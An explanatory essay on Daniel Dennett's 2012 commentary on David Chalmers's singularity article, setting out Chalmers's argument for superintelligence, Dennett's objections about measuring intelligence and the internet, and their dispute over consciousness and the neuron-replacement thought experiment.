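# Dennett's "The Mystery of David Chalmers" and his doubts about the singularity

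## What was Dennett replying to?

*The Mystery of David Chalmers* (*Journal of Consciousness Studies*, 2012, volume 19, no. 1–2, pages 86–95), by Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher at Tufts University, is a commentary on a much longer article about the singularity by the Australian philosopher David Chalmers. The singularity, or intelligence explosion, is a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. The mystery in Dennett's title, however, is Chalmers's view of consciousness, which has little to do with the singularity. Chalmers thinks that someone could know everything physical about a brain and still not know what it is like to have its experiences. Dennett thought this was a mistake, and he wanted to know why Chalmers, who agreed with him that a machine could be conscious, kept making it.

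Dennett was replying to Chalmers's *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), a 59-page article in volume 17 of the same journal. It grew out of a talk Chalmers gave at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York and again at a consciousness conference in Tucson in 2010. Awret (2012), in his *Introduction* to the commentaries, recalls that he and Chalmers came up with the plan for a special issue at a party at the end of the Tucson conference. They got enough commentaries for two issues. Imprint Academic, the journal's publisher, lists 13 in the first, including Dennett's. The rest came out later in 2012 in volume 19, no. 7–8, along with Chalmers's answer to all 26, *The Singularity: A Reply to Commentators* (2012). The whole exchange also appears in a book, *The Singularity* (2016), by Awret and Chalmers.

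The commentators included nine academic philosophers, eight AI researchers, and others from fields as far apart as economics and psychiatry. In his reply, Chalmers sorted the 26 pieces by their attitude to the singularity. About four expected it outright, another eleven or so were sympathetic, and seven rejected the idea. He put Dennett among three mild sceptics who played the singularity down without quite saying it would not happen. He also counted Dennett's piece as one of only three that were mainly about consciousness. Dennett makes a few remarks against the singularity, on measuring intelligence and on the more pressing matter of our dependence on the internet, but Awret describes him as setting the subject aside.

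### The argument for superintelligence

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better machine than any person could. Since people designed the first machine, the second would be better than the first. The second could then do the same, and so on, until human intelligence was far behind. In the passage that Chalmers quotes, Good concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make". (Good's sentence goes on, as an excerpt on Bookmate, an e-book site, shows: all this holds provided that the machine is docile enough to tell people how to control it.)

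Chalmers wanted a version with numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. He uses three labels. AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. With his time frames written in, the argument of Chalmers runs as follows, and every line carries the rider "absent defeaters":

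1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. So there will be AI++ within centuries, allowing perhaps an extra century or so.

These time frames are deliberately loose. Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and in 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. In 2010, Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he gave it a better than even chance before 2100. He thought "within years" was a reasonable guess for the later steps, and wrote "within decades" to be safe. He expected those steps to go fast partly because an AI+ would run on hardware much faster than a brain.

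A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war and a decision, by people or by the machines themselves, not to build successors. The exception for defeaters weakens Chalmers's conclusion but doesn't make it trivial, because he doesn't count everything that would block a singularity as a defeater. If machines turned out to be unable to design better machines, for example, that would make one of his premises false instead. He thought the most likely obstacle was a lack of will. But when he put the question to cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they doubted that the American government would try to prevent AI+, because holding back would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first.

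### Why there would be AI, and then AI+

Chalmers gives two arguments that there will be AI at all. One is from brain emulation, which means simulating a brain's internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce its owner's behavior. He argues that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts obey laws and interact lawfully, and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. The emulation will behave much as an intelligent person does, and that is enough for AI.

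Several well-known critics of AI deny that any computer could do this. The philosopher J. R. Lucas appealed to Gödel's theorem, and the physicist Roger Penrose to quantum processes in the brain that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers thinks they are wrong, but he also points out that the argument doesn't require an AI to be an ordinary computer. If brains use some exotic physical process, engineers can try to use it too. He takes more seriously the objection that something nonphysical affects the brain, since perhaps nobody could build that, but he sees little evidence for it. Although he calls himself a dualist, he still regards the brain as a mechanical system.

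The other, weaker argument starts from evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. People have foresight, so they should be able to produce intelligence too, and much faster. In the commentaries, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that intelligent beings will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, even if it evolves on almost no others. Our existence is therefore poor evidence that intelligence is easy to produce. In his reply, Chalmers still thought the argument worth taking seriously, but because of this worry and another about the complexity of evolutionary history, he gave it a secondary role and rested the premise mainly on emulation.

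To get from AI to AI+, Chalmers relies on "extendible" methods, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but it is not obviously extendible, since, as Chalmers remarks, better sex does not produce smarter babies. Brain emulation is not clearly extendible either, because past a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Machine learning is extendible, because anyone with a learning algorithm that yields human-level AI can improve the algorithm or train the system for longer. Chalmers expects that AI will either come from an extendible method or, if emulation comes first, help people find one. A critic could reply that humans happen to be at the top of the scale of possible intelligence, or that our ability to create intelligence stops at exactly our own level. Either is possible, but would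 be an odd coincidence.

### The proportionality thesis

The step from AI+ to AI++ uses Good's reasoning again, and it depends on the assumption that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good did not spell out this assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis.

Suppose that people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. By the thesis, a designer that is 10% more intelligent can design systems that are 10% more intelligent, so this machine can build one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so can every machine after it. After *n* generations, intelligence is 1.1ⁿ times its starting value, or about 2.6 times after ten generations and 11 times after 25. At generation 49 it passes 100 times, the figure Chalmers uses to illustrate superintelligence.

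Suppose instead that the gains halve each time, so that the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its makers, the second is 5% more intelligent than the first, and the third is 2.5% more intelligent than the second. Intelligence reaches 1.18 times its starting value after three generations and 1.21 times after five, and to two decimal places it stays at 1.21 however many generations follow. Every machine is still more intelligent than whatever built it, so Good's reasoning, taken as a claim that each machine can improve on itself, holds at every step, even though the series never reaches anything like superintelligence.

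The AI researcher Drew McDermott pointed out in his commentary that a series of ever smaller increases can approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule out such a series because they require each machine to exceed its maker by at least some fixed amount. This answers McDermott's formal point but, as Chalmers acknowledges, doesn't show that there will always be a next machine that meets the requirement. The premise that there will be one rests on the proportionality thesis.

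Chalmers supports the thesis by observing that small differences in ability between designers can make large differences in what they design. On a scale from mice to superintelligence, Alan Turing was fairly close to an average person, but he helped invent the computer, while the average person designs nothing important. This is weak evidence, because Turing's designs were not more intelligent than Turing. The example shows that a little extra intelligence can have big effects, but not that one of those effects is a still more intelligent designer. Chalmers's fallback is that even a modest gain in intelligence would produce some of the same results if combined with a huge gain in speed. He also notes that the thesis only has to hold for one type of system that people can build, and only for as many generations as are needed.

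A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences came up with a parody of the argument that helps test intuitions about it. Suppose we trained a "superteacher", someone who teaches better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better ones, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone would expect that to happen. Chalmers points out that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that pupils' brains have limits anyway. A defender of the singularity has to argue separately that designing AI is different. It may well be, since designers of machines don't have to work with the human brain.

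Chalmers thought that the prospects for a full singularity might turn largely on this thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on it. (By Awret's account the AI researcher Igor Aleksander did suggest that extra intelligence may bring diminishing returns in the ability to design.)

The argument also assumes that intelligence is a single thing that can be measured and compared across very different systems. For readers who doubt that, Chalmers offers a version that doesn't mention intelligence. It requires only a capacity that grows by the same mechanism, such as the ability to program, and a second capacity that people care about and that increases with the first, such as some kind of reasoning. If better programmers can always create better programmers, and better programmers also reason better, then both abilities will explode. Chalmers admits that how closely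 such abilities are linked in machines is an open question.

### Where consciousness comes in

Chalmers's argument doesn't depend on whether machines can be conscious, because he measures intelligence wholly by behaviour, meaning a system's physical outputs and its dispositions to produce them. John Searle and Ned Block, two philosophers who doubt that a simulated brain would have a mind, can therefore accept the whole argument. They would only add that the superintelligence might not have a mind, even though it would still cure diseases or fight wars.

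Chalmers turns to consciousness late in the article, when he asks what place humans might have in a world with AI++. One possibility is uploading, which means moving the processes of a brain to a computer, all at once or part by part. Anyone considering this will want to know whether the upload would be conscious, which depends on what consciousness requires. According to biological theories, only a living thing can be conscious, whereas according to functionalism, as Chalmers uses the word here, a system needs the right causal organisation, which silicon can provide as well as neurons. Chalmers says that he and Dennett are both functionalists in this sense, so both would expect a good enough upload to be conscious.

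They disagree on a different question, which is how consciousness relates to the physical processes that go with it. The question is usually introduced with a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a neuroscientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. If she does not know what it is like to see red, then complete physical knowledge does not settle the facts about experience, and there is what Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, calls an epistemic gap. In the article on the singularity, he expresses the same idea by saying that consciousness seems to be a "further fact" about a system. The view that there is such a gap is the further-fact view.

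A type-A materialist holds that consciousness is physical and that there is no gap. On this view, once science has explained everything a brain does, including how its owner comes to talk about experiences, nothing is left to explain. When Mary first sees red, she gains at most a new ability, such as recognising the colour. Chalmers names Dennett as a type-A materialist.

Type-B materialism is the view that consciousness is physical even though there is a gap. On this view, Mary does learn something when she leaves the room, but it is an old fact in a new guise, much as someone who knows all about water might learn that it is H₂O. Property dualists, including Chalmers, agree that she learns something, but they conclude that consciousness involves properties beyond the physical ones.

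The views also differ on zombies, which in philosophy are imaginary beings physically identical to us but without consciousness. Type-A materialists think the idea doesn't make sense on reflection. Type-B materialists think it makes sense but that no such being is possible. Chalmers thinks zombies probably cannot exist under our laws of nature but could have existed under different ones.

| | Is there an epistemic gap? | Is there anything over and above the physical? | What does a conscious system need? |
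| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dennett (type-A materialist) | No | No | The right organisation |
| Block (type-B materialist) | Yes | No | Leans towards biology |
| Chalmers (property dualist) | Yes | Yes | The right organisation |

The last column does not follow from the other two. Block is a materialist, like Dennett, yet he has doubts about conscious machines. Chalmers says people are sometimes puzzled to find a dualist so friendly to machine consciousness. He replies that the question of what consciousness goes along with is largely independent of the question of whether it is the same thing. He adds that most materialists in philosophy are type-B, so they agree with him, against Dennett, that the gap exists. Dennett thinks the two questions are less independent than that. Chalmers defends functionalism with a thought experiment about replacing a brain piece by piece, and Dennett thinks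 Chalmers should have concluded from it that there is no gap.

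## Why did Dennett doubt the singularity, and did he answer the argument?

Dennett briefly gave two reasons for doubting the singularity. He writes that the "first thirty-odd pages" of Chalmers's article did not change his mind about the topic. Those pages include the whole argument for superintelligence, but they only led him to conclude that thinking about the singularity is imprudent, because it distracts people from a worse threat, the internet. His other reason, as Chalmers reports it, is that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so anthropocentric that it distorts what they want to measure. Chalmers calls this Dennett's only concrete objection.

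### Measuring intelligence

IQ, the most familiar measure of intelligence, shows why someone might worry. An IQ score gives a person's position among other people, and psychologists set the average at 100. A score of 140 therefore doesn't mean 40% more intelligence than average, and a machine that beats every human has no clear position on the scale. Researchers could instead count how many test questions the machine answers correctly, but test designers chose those questions because they separate one person from another. Long multiplication separates people, so it could be on the test, and a pocket calculator would do it very well. Nearly everyone can recognise a cup from an odd angle, so the test would leave that task out, and a machine that couldn't do it would lose no marks.

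Chalmers had already conceded much of this. Many researchers believe in general intelligence, or *g*, a single factor behind people's performance on many mental tasks. In the original article, Chalmers notes that others reject it (Cosma Shalizi argues that *g* is a statistical artifact). Chalmers adds that even if abilities are correlated in humans, they may not be in machines.

He also raised a more damaging version of the worry, about the scale used to measure intelligence. Suppose that each machine in a series builds the next, and that the first four score 1, 2, 4 and 8 on some test, so intelligence doubles each generation. On a new scale that adds one point for each doubling of the old score, the same machines score 1, 2, 3 and 4. The third is then only 1.5 times as intelligent as the second, so intelligence no longer doubles each generation. A scale that gives each machine 2 minus 1/(its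 original score) is even worse for the argument, because no machine in the series can ever reach 2.

| | Original scale | Logarithmic rescaling | Bounded rescaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First machine | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second machine | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Third machine | 4 | 3 | 1.75 |
| Fourth machine | 8 | 4 | 1.875 |
| Eighth machine | 128 | 8 | 1.992 |

All three scales rank the same machines in the same order, but the first shows an explosion and the last shows diminishing returns. Temperature has a similar problem. When a day warms from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius, the number doubles, but in Fahrenheit it only rises from 50 to 68. Physicists can use absolute zero to determine which ratios are meaningful, but intelligence has no agreed equivalent.

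Chalmers accepts that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, there will almost certainly be a rescaled measure on which it fails. His solution is to allow only measures that fit our intuitive judgments of intelligence well enough for "superintelligence" to mean something far beyond us. Dennett's complaint could weaken this solution, because our intuitive judgments come from dealing with people and a few kinds of animal. If they are a poor guide to other minds, we can't rely on them to choose a measure either.

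Chalmers replies that an anthropocentric measure will at least capture something humans care about, so if the argument is sound, its conclusion will still matter enormously. He adds that the argument may also hold for some less anthropocentric measure that humans did not devise.

The first point is right that the conclusion is important, but it assumes that the argument is sound, which depends partly on the measure. For example, the first machine might beat its makers by 10% on a test of reasoning, an ability people care about. If doing well on that test has little to do with being good at building machines, the improvement could stop there. The second point is only that the argument *may* work on another measure, which Dennett could grant.

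### The argument without intelligence

Chalmers had a better answer in the original article, in a section Dennett would have reached in the thirty-odd pages he read. There Chalmers gives a version of the argument that replaces intelligence with narrower capacities. He uses G for a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming, and H for one that people care about, such as reasoning.

To make this precise, give every system a positive number for its level of G, and write G′ for the highest level of G in any system that it can create. G is self-amplifying, starting from humans, on two conditions:

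- Humans can create a system with more G than they have themselves.
- Whenever one system in the resulting line has more G than another, its G′ is also higher, by at least the same ratio.

Suppose human programmers score 100 and can build a machine that scores 110. The machine is 1.1 times as good as its makers, so the best system it can build must be at least 1.1 times as good as the best they can build, which means a score of at least 121. The gains then compound as they did for intelligence.

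The condition on H is weaker, requiring only that for any level of H, some level of G guarantees a higher one. H can therefore grow much more slowly than G. Suppose programming ability grows 10% per generation, and it takes a thousandfold rise in programming ability to produce a hundredfold rise in reasoning. The machines then reach that hundredfold rise by generation 73, instead of generation 49 if both abilities grew at the same rate.

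This removes the need for a human measure of intelligence in general, so it answers Dennett's objection as Chalmers reports it. But it still assumes a lot. Humans must be able to build the first machine that programs better than they do, and the condition on G′ must hold. That condition is the proportionality thesis applied to programming, and someone who doubted the thesis for intelligence may well doubt it here.

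The problem of scales also comes back, because the condition compares ratios. Suppose the scores in the table measure programming ability. On the original scale, a machine that scores 1 can build one that scores 2, and a machine that scores 2 can build one that scores 4. Doubling the ability doubles the building capacity, as the condition requires. On the logarithmic scale, the same two machines score 1 and 2 and can build machines that score 2 and 3. Doubling the ability now multiplies the building capacity by only 1.5, so the condition fails. The advantage of the restatement is that particular abilities often have natural units. For example, the number of hours needed to write a given program means the same thing for a person and a machine.

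The remaining assumption is that H rises with G. Chalmers lists capacities people might care about in a singularity, including those to do science, create weapons, bring about world peace and be happy. He points out that most of them don't amplify themselves. Being happy, for example, doesn't obviously help anyone create happier beings. Such capacities will explode only if they are linked to one that does amplify itself, and he finds this more plausible for science than for happiness. He weakens the assumption in two ways. Like the proportionality thesis, the link only has to hold within one type of system. And G could be linked to the capacity to *create* systems with H. A brilliant machine designer might be miserable and still be able to design happy machines, if it wanted to. Chalmers suspects that there are enough links of this kind to make an explosion interesting.

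Elsewhere in his reply, Chalmers also describes superintelligence, or something near it, in a way that hardly needs a scale. He imagines a being that could achieve in one second as much as the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, achieved with hundreds of geniuses over five years (about 158 million seconds). People who disagree about how to measure intelligence could still agree that such a being would be far beyond us. Chalmers says the gap is at least as large as the one between a human and a dog, even if it is not as large as the one between a human and a mouse.

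### The internet

Dennett's other objection is to thinking about the singularity, rather than to the argument itself. He calls such thinking a "singularly imprudent pastime", despite its "air of cautious foresight". He says the much more serious threat is that we are becoming enslaved by the internet, or already are. He continued to warn about dependence on machines for years afterwards.

Chalmers answers this along with a similar complaint from Drew McDermott, who thought environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war was a more important topic. Chalmers replies that a topic can still be important even if another is more so. If there is even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century, he says, at least a hundred or so people should be thinking hard about it now. That leaves thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment. The thinking might turn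 out to be useless, but nobody can judge that without first doing a good deal of it.

This answer is incomplete, because Dennett wrote that the singularity *deflects* attention from the internet. That is a causal claim, and it could be true even if both subjects are important. Chalmers's numbers still largely answer it. A hundred people was about one in 70 million of the world's population in 2012, and it's hard to believe that losing them would hold back the study of the internet.

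A defender of Dennett could say that the scarce resource may be the attention of newspapers, governments and the public, rather than that of specialists. A story about machines taking over could crowd out a duller one about people who can't manage without their phones. Chalmers's hundred researchers don't settle that, because the size of a research field is a poor guide to how much public attention its subject gets. But this version of the charge needs evidence that people who hear about superintelligence worry less about the internet as a result, and Dennett cites none in making the charge. The effect could just as easily be the opposite, since people who start to worry about very powerful machines may become more suspicious of the ones they already depend on.

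The two men probably also disagreed about the odds. Dennett says the internet threat "shows no sign of being an idle fantasy", which suggests he thought the singularity did show signs of being one. Chalmers's case for a hundred researchers is strong if the chance of a singularity in the next century is 1%, but it fails if the chance is one in a billion. So to dismiss the subject, Dennett would need a reason to think the chance is tiny, and to find one he would have to say what is wrong with the argument for superintelligence.

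### Did Dennett touch a premise?

Chalmers concludes that Dennett gives no reason to deny any of the premises. This is plainly correct for the internet remark, because a claim can be true even if it is imprudent to dwell on it. If someone used the remark to argue that the internet will leave people too distracted or helpless ever to create AI+, they would be describing a defeater, and Chalmers's conclusion already makes an exception for defeaters.

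Dennett's remark about measurement is a harder case. Chalmers's original article says that if intelligence can't be compared between systems, the notions of AI+ and AI++ don't make sense. A reader persuaded by Dennett would therefore have some reason not to accept the second and third premises, because they would have no clear meaning, but no reason to call them false. Chalmers's verdict is true as he words it, but it doesn't address this possibility. Still, the version with G and H was meant to meet the difficulty, and Chalmers mentions no response to it from Dennett. He says that Dennett engaged with his arguments "just for a moment".

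That fits the label of mild sceptic, which Dennett shares with the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Jesse Prinz. Neither of them denied a premise either, and Awret says that Hanson accepts all three. As Chalmers describes it, Hanson objected that the conclusion is too weak to be interesting, because IQ scores already rise by about three points a decade and culture keeps developing, so very great intelligence will come anyway. Chalmers answers that three points a decade is 90 points in 300 years, which might produce something at the level of AI+ but nowhere near AI++. Prinz predicted a defeater, suggesting that if a singularity is likely, we are probably already living in a simulation, and that its makers will destroy us before we can threaten them.

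McDermott, by contrast, challenged the premises. One objection in McDermott (2012), *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers*, was that the gains could keep getting smaller. Chalmers replied that his definitions require a fixed minimum gain. The table above shows that the same machines can meet this requirement on one scale and fail it on another. Their gains are 1, 2 and 4 on the original scale, but 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 on the bounded scale, where they will eventually fall below any fixed minimum. Dennett's complaint about measurement could have strengthened McDermott's objection, but neither of them combined the two.

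McDermott also argued that no method of building AI can be extended without limit. Chalmers replies that his argument needs an extendible method only for the step from AI to AI+, where a small extension is enough. After that, he expects more intelligent systems to come up with new methods, and sometimes to switch to a quite different design instead of gradually improving the old one.

This is a good reply to the claim about limits, but McDermott seems to have gone further. According to Awret, he argued that none of the three methods Chalmers had proposed (direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution) was extendible. He also held that nobody can count on better hardware, because breakthroughs in its design are discontinuous and unpredictable. If none of these methods could be extended even slightly, Chalmers would lose his main support for the second premise.

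McDermott granted that AI+ is possible. According to Chalmers, McDermott thought it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed to sustain a civilisation were also the maximum possible. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if that minimum were even close to the maximum, because evolution has explored so little of the range of possible systems. He admits that he has no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible.

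In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad has since made the kind of attack that Chalmers hoped his commentators would make. He argues that the hypothesis rests on assumptions about growth that its defenders, including Chalmers, have not supported well enough. For example, he objects that the comparison between Turing and an average person is at best evidence that design ability increases in proportion to intelligence at some points, whereas an explosion requires this to continue to hold as intelligence increases.

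## Why did Dennett think Chalmers's own argument counted against him?

Dennett's case against Chalmers starts from a thought experiment they both liked, in which a patient's brain is replaced piece by piece. Dennett agreed with Chalmers that the patient would stay conscious to the end, but he thought anyone who accepts this reasoning should give up the further-fact view. Awret summarises the challenge as the claim that Chalmers's own work, published in 1996, shows the view is unfounded.

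### The mystery story

Dennett begins by praising Chalmers's article on the singularity as clear, fair and scholarly. He then calls it "a mystery story of sorts" and a "cunningly devised intellectual trap" whose solution comes only at the end. He reads the singularity as the surface plot of an article that is really about what Chalmers thinks of consciousness.

The article's order makes this reading tempting, because Chalmers turns to consciousness only in the ninth section, where the replacement argument appears.

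Chalmers calls this a misreading, because his views on consciousness play only a marginal role in the article. He is mostly right. The argument for superintelligence doesn't depend on consciousness, and his optimism about uploads comes from functionalism, which Dennett shares. The further-fact view does matter to uploading, though. If there is an epistemic gap, knowing exactly how an upload works isn't enough to tell whether it is conscious, as it would be without the gap. Anyone thinking of uploading then needs some other reason to expect to be conscious afterwards, and Chalmers offers the replacement argument as that reason. So Dennett found a real connection between consciousness and the singularity, but it falls far short of explaining the whole article.

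### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers worked out the argument in the mid-1990s, in the paper "Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia" and in his book *The Conscious Mind*. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks or the way a toothache hurts.) Suppose a surgeon replaces one neuron with a chip that responds to signals from its neighbours exactly as the neuron would have. The rest of the brain therefore carries on as before. The surgeon then replaces the other neurons one by one until the whole brain is silicon, and at every stage the patient talks and acts just as he would have without the surgery.

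Suppose the all-silicon patient is not conscious. He was conscious at the start, so he lost his consciousness at some stage, either suddenly or gradually.

If his consciousness disappeared suddenly, then replacing just one of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons took him from full consciousness to none. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that the laws of nature contain a jump like that. The surgeon could also replace that neuron bit by bit, and then an even smaller change would have to cause the loss.

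If the patient lost consciousness gradually, there was a stage at which his experiences were much fainter than ours. Chalmers calls the patient at this stage Joe and imagines him at a basketball game, among fans in bright red and yellow. Joe says that the colours are dazzling, and he believes it, because his brain is organised exactly as it was before the operation. But he actually experiences something like a washed-out pink. Joe is conscious, rational and paying attention, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. Chalmers thinks this is very implausible, since nothing we know of conscious beings suggests that their judgments can differ so completely from their experiences. He concludes that Joe's experiences don't fade, and that the all-silicon patient is conscious.

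Asking Joe would not reveal whether his experience had faded. The chips send the same signals as neurons to whatever parts of the brain produce his reports, so he would report bright red either way. Chalmers has to rely on the premise that conscious, rational beings are not that badly mistaken about their own experiences. The premise is reasonable for the people we know, but no experiment on Joe could confirm that it holds for him.

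Even if the silicon patient has experiences, they might differ from the original ones. Perhaps ripe tomatoes look to him the way the sky looks to us. Chalmers tries to rule this out with his "dancing qualia" argument. If experience changes from red to blue somewhere between the original brain and the silicon one, there must be two stages, differing in perhaps a tenth of the brain, at which the same tomato looks noticeably different. Chalmers imagines giving the person at the earlier stage a backup, the silicon circuit that makes the difference, and a switch that puts either the old circuit or the backup in control. Flipping the switch would turn the tomato from red to blue in the person's experience, and flipping it back would turn it red again. But because the two circuits do the same job, the person would notice nothing, even while staring at the tomato. Chalmers finds this as hard to believe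 as Joe's case, and concludes that systems with the same organisation have the same kind of experiences.

A similar switch appears in Dennett's 1978 story *Where Am I?*. Surgeons remove the narrator's brain, keep it alive in a vat and connect it to his body by radio. Later he learns that technicians have built a computer duplicate of the brain, which receives the same inputs, and that a switch determines which of the two controls his body. He flips it and can find no difference. Chalmers had not cited the story in his discussion of uploading. In a footnote to his reply, he apologised to Dennett for the omission and said the story had influenced him significantly. He explained that such classics are easy to treat as common background, as people do with Turing's work.

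### Dennett's challenge and Chalmers's two answers

Chalmers rejects fading and dancing qualia because they would separate what people experience from what they think they experience. Dennett had argued for decades that no such separation is possible. In his view, experiences can't differ unless the difference affects something a person can notice, say or do. So when Chalmers refused to believe in Joe, he seemed to Dennett to have accepted this view. Dennett thought that someone who reasons this way, and who ignores *merely* logical possibilities, should become a type-A materialist.

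Chalmers first answers that fading and dancing qualia are strange but not logically impossible. Joe's case would be a surprising fact about nature, but it can be described without contradiction.

Dennett says that mere logical possibilities are not worth taking seriously. That is usually good advice. Geologists are right to ignore the logical possibility that the universe began five minutes ago, complete with fossils and false memories. But the dispute over the epistemic gap is about whether the facts about experience follow from the physical facts. Type-A materialists claim that they do, in roughly the way that whether a king is in check follows from the positions of the pieces on a chessboard. If it is even logically possible for the physical facts to be as they are without any experience, that claim is false. So Chalmers can't set logical possibilities aside without giving up the question.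 He adds that people can believe in the gap without talking about logical possibility. Kurzweil, for instance, considers zombies "scientifically irrelevant" because nobody could observe one, yet he thinks there is a gap.

The other answer is that the replacement argument only compares two kinds of system. Its conclusion is that if a biological brain is conscious, then a silicon brain with the same organisation, in the same world, is conscious too. This leaves open how either brain's consciousness is related to its physical processes. Chalmers sums this up as "epistemic gap in, epistemic gap out", meaning that someone who believes there is no gap between physical processes and consciousness for neurons will conclude that there is none for silicon, and someone who believes there is a gap for neurons will conclude that there is an equally large one for silicon.

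This second answer works even if the first one fails. Suppose Dennett is right that fading and dancing qualia are logically impossible, and imagine a world that is physically just like ours but in which nobody has ever been conscious. Surgeons there replace a patient's neurons one by one. The patient has no experiences before or after the operation, so no experiences have faded, and there are none for a switch to change.

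| | Original brain | Half silicon | All silicon | Ruled out if qualia can't vanish, fade or dance? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consciousness remains | Conscious | Conscious | Conscious | No |
| Consciousness fades | Conscious | Dimly conscious | Not conscious | Yes |
| Consciousness vanishes suddenly | Conscious | Conscious or not | Not conscious | Yes |
| Zombie world | Not conscious | Not conscious | Not conscious | No |

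So Dennett can't get from the replacement argument's conclusion to type-A materialism. He might get there if Joe's case is impossible because having a bright red experience simply *consists* in being disposed to make certain judgments and react in certain ways. The patient in the zombie world would then have bright red experiences too, because he makes the same judgments and has the same reactions. He wouldn't be a zombie, and the gap would disappear. But this reason is already type-A materialism, or very close to it, and Chalmers never used it. He needs only the weaker premise that, in our world, conscious and rational beings are not wildly wrong about what they experience. A zombie doesn't violate that premise, because it is not conscious.

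Dennett could also ask why Chalmers is entitled to the weaker premise. If experiences and judgments are separate things connected only by a law of nature, why expect that law to hold for a brain that is half silicon, when nobody has ever observed one? A type-A materialist doesn't need such a law. Chalmers can reply that a law that applies whatever a brain is made of is simpler than one that makes an exception for silicon. He admits that his reasons are not conclusive, any more than our reasons for thinking that other people are conscious. His reliance on such a law is a real weakness, and it may be a reason to prefer materialism. But it doesn't favour Dennett's kind in particular, because type-B materialists, who accept the gap, can also say that consciousness just is a certain organisation.

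### Faith, fame and Freud

Dennett thought the argument should have converted Chalmers, so he needed another explanation for why it had not. Near the end of the commentary he offered seven. Chalmers mentions faith, fame and Freud among them and calls the exercise "hopeless". He says he has no objection to psychoanalysis in philosophy, but that his reasons for believing in the gap are very widely shared, even by people as reductionist as Kurzweil and the psychologist Steven Pinker. It is hard to see how faith or fame would explain why they believe in it too.

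That is a good reply to explanations about Chalmers personally, but it doesn't show that the intuition is correct, since many intelligent people can share an illusion. Chalmers concedes this, and says that a deeper analysis might reveal a subtle mistake of that kind. He notes that Dennett had attempted such analyses in his "more serious moments", and hopes he will again.

Chalmers also accuses Dennett of misquoting him as saying that there is no point in giving him counterarguments because none could shake his intuition. Chalmers replies that he enjoys counterarguments very much, but they must not assume what they are supposed to prove, and he thinks Dennett's do.

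That complaint goes back to an earlier exchange in the same journal. Dennett (1996) had invented a scientist called Crock, a play on the name of the biologist Francis Crick. Crock sets aside a "hard" problem of perception while he works on the easier ones, without noticing that nothing will remain of it once he has solved them. Dennett thought that Crick and Chalmers were making the same mistake about consciousness, and that researchers should immediately start breaking qualia down into parts. Chalmers replied in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* (1997) that the comparison assumes its conclusion. He argued that people who ask about perception or life want to know how a system does certain things, so explaining how it does them is enough. Experience seems to need explaining in addition to anything the system does, he said, and Dennett had given no independent reason to think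 otherwise. Dennett could have made the same complaint about Chalmers, who treats as a plain fact what Dennett thinks is an illusion.

### Why people think there is a hard problem

Dennett returned to the more serious kind of explanation in 2015. In *How our Belief in Qualia Evolved, and Why We Care so much*, he welcomed the philosopher David Baßler's account of why our "deluded belief in qualia" persists. The idea, which Dennett had been developing himself, is that a brain constantly predicts things, including its owner's reactions. Someone who sees a baby expects to feel drawn to it and to want to protect it. When those expectations come true, the baby seems to have a special property, cuteness, that causes the reactions. Dennett thought the sweetness of honey and the redness of red arise in much the same way. In his view, people mistake facts about their own dispositions for simple qualities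 they have found in the world or in their minds.

Chalmers took up the same project in "The Meta-Problem of Consciousness" (2018). The hard problem is to explain why physical processes come with experience at all. The meta-problem is to explain why people *think* there is a hard problem. People express that thought in speech and writing, which are behaviour, so neuroscience should be able to explain them. When Chalmers typed the words "hard problem", signals from his brain moved his fingers. His zombie twin would type the same words for the same physical reasons. Chalmers therefore looked for an explanation that neither assumes nor denies that anybody is conscious.

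One promising idea is that a brain keeps a simplified model of its own states. The brain can tell that it is seeing red but has no information about how it does this, so it describes red as a simple quality that no mechanism could explain. The SelfAwarePatterns blog post *David Chalmers on the meta-problem of consciousness* (2019) compares this to watching a magic show without seeing what happens backstage.

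An explanation like this suits illusionists, who think that consciousness, at least as Chalmers conceives of it, only seems to exist. They can argue that if a belief can be fully explained without the thing it is about, it is true only by luck. My belief that there is a table in front of me isn't lucky in this way, because the table is part of the reason I have it. Chalmers took illusionism very seriously but rejected it, chiefly because he thinks it is obvious that people feel pain. He also held that solving the meta-problem might leave the hard problem unsolved, since explaining why people believe something doesn't show that they are wrong.

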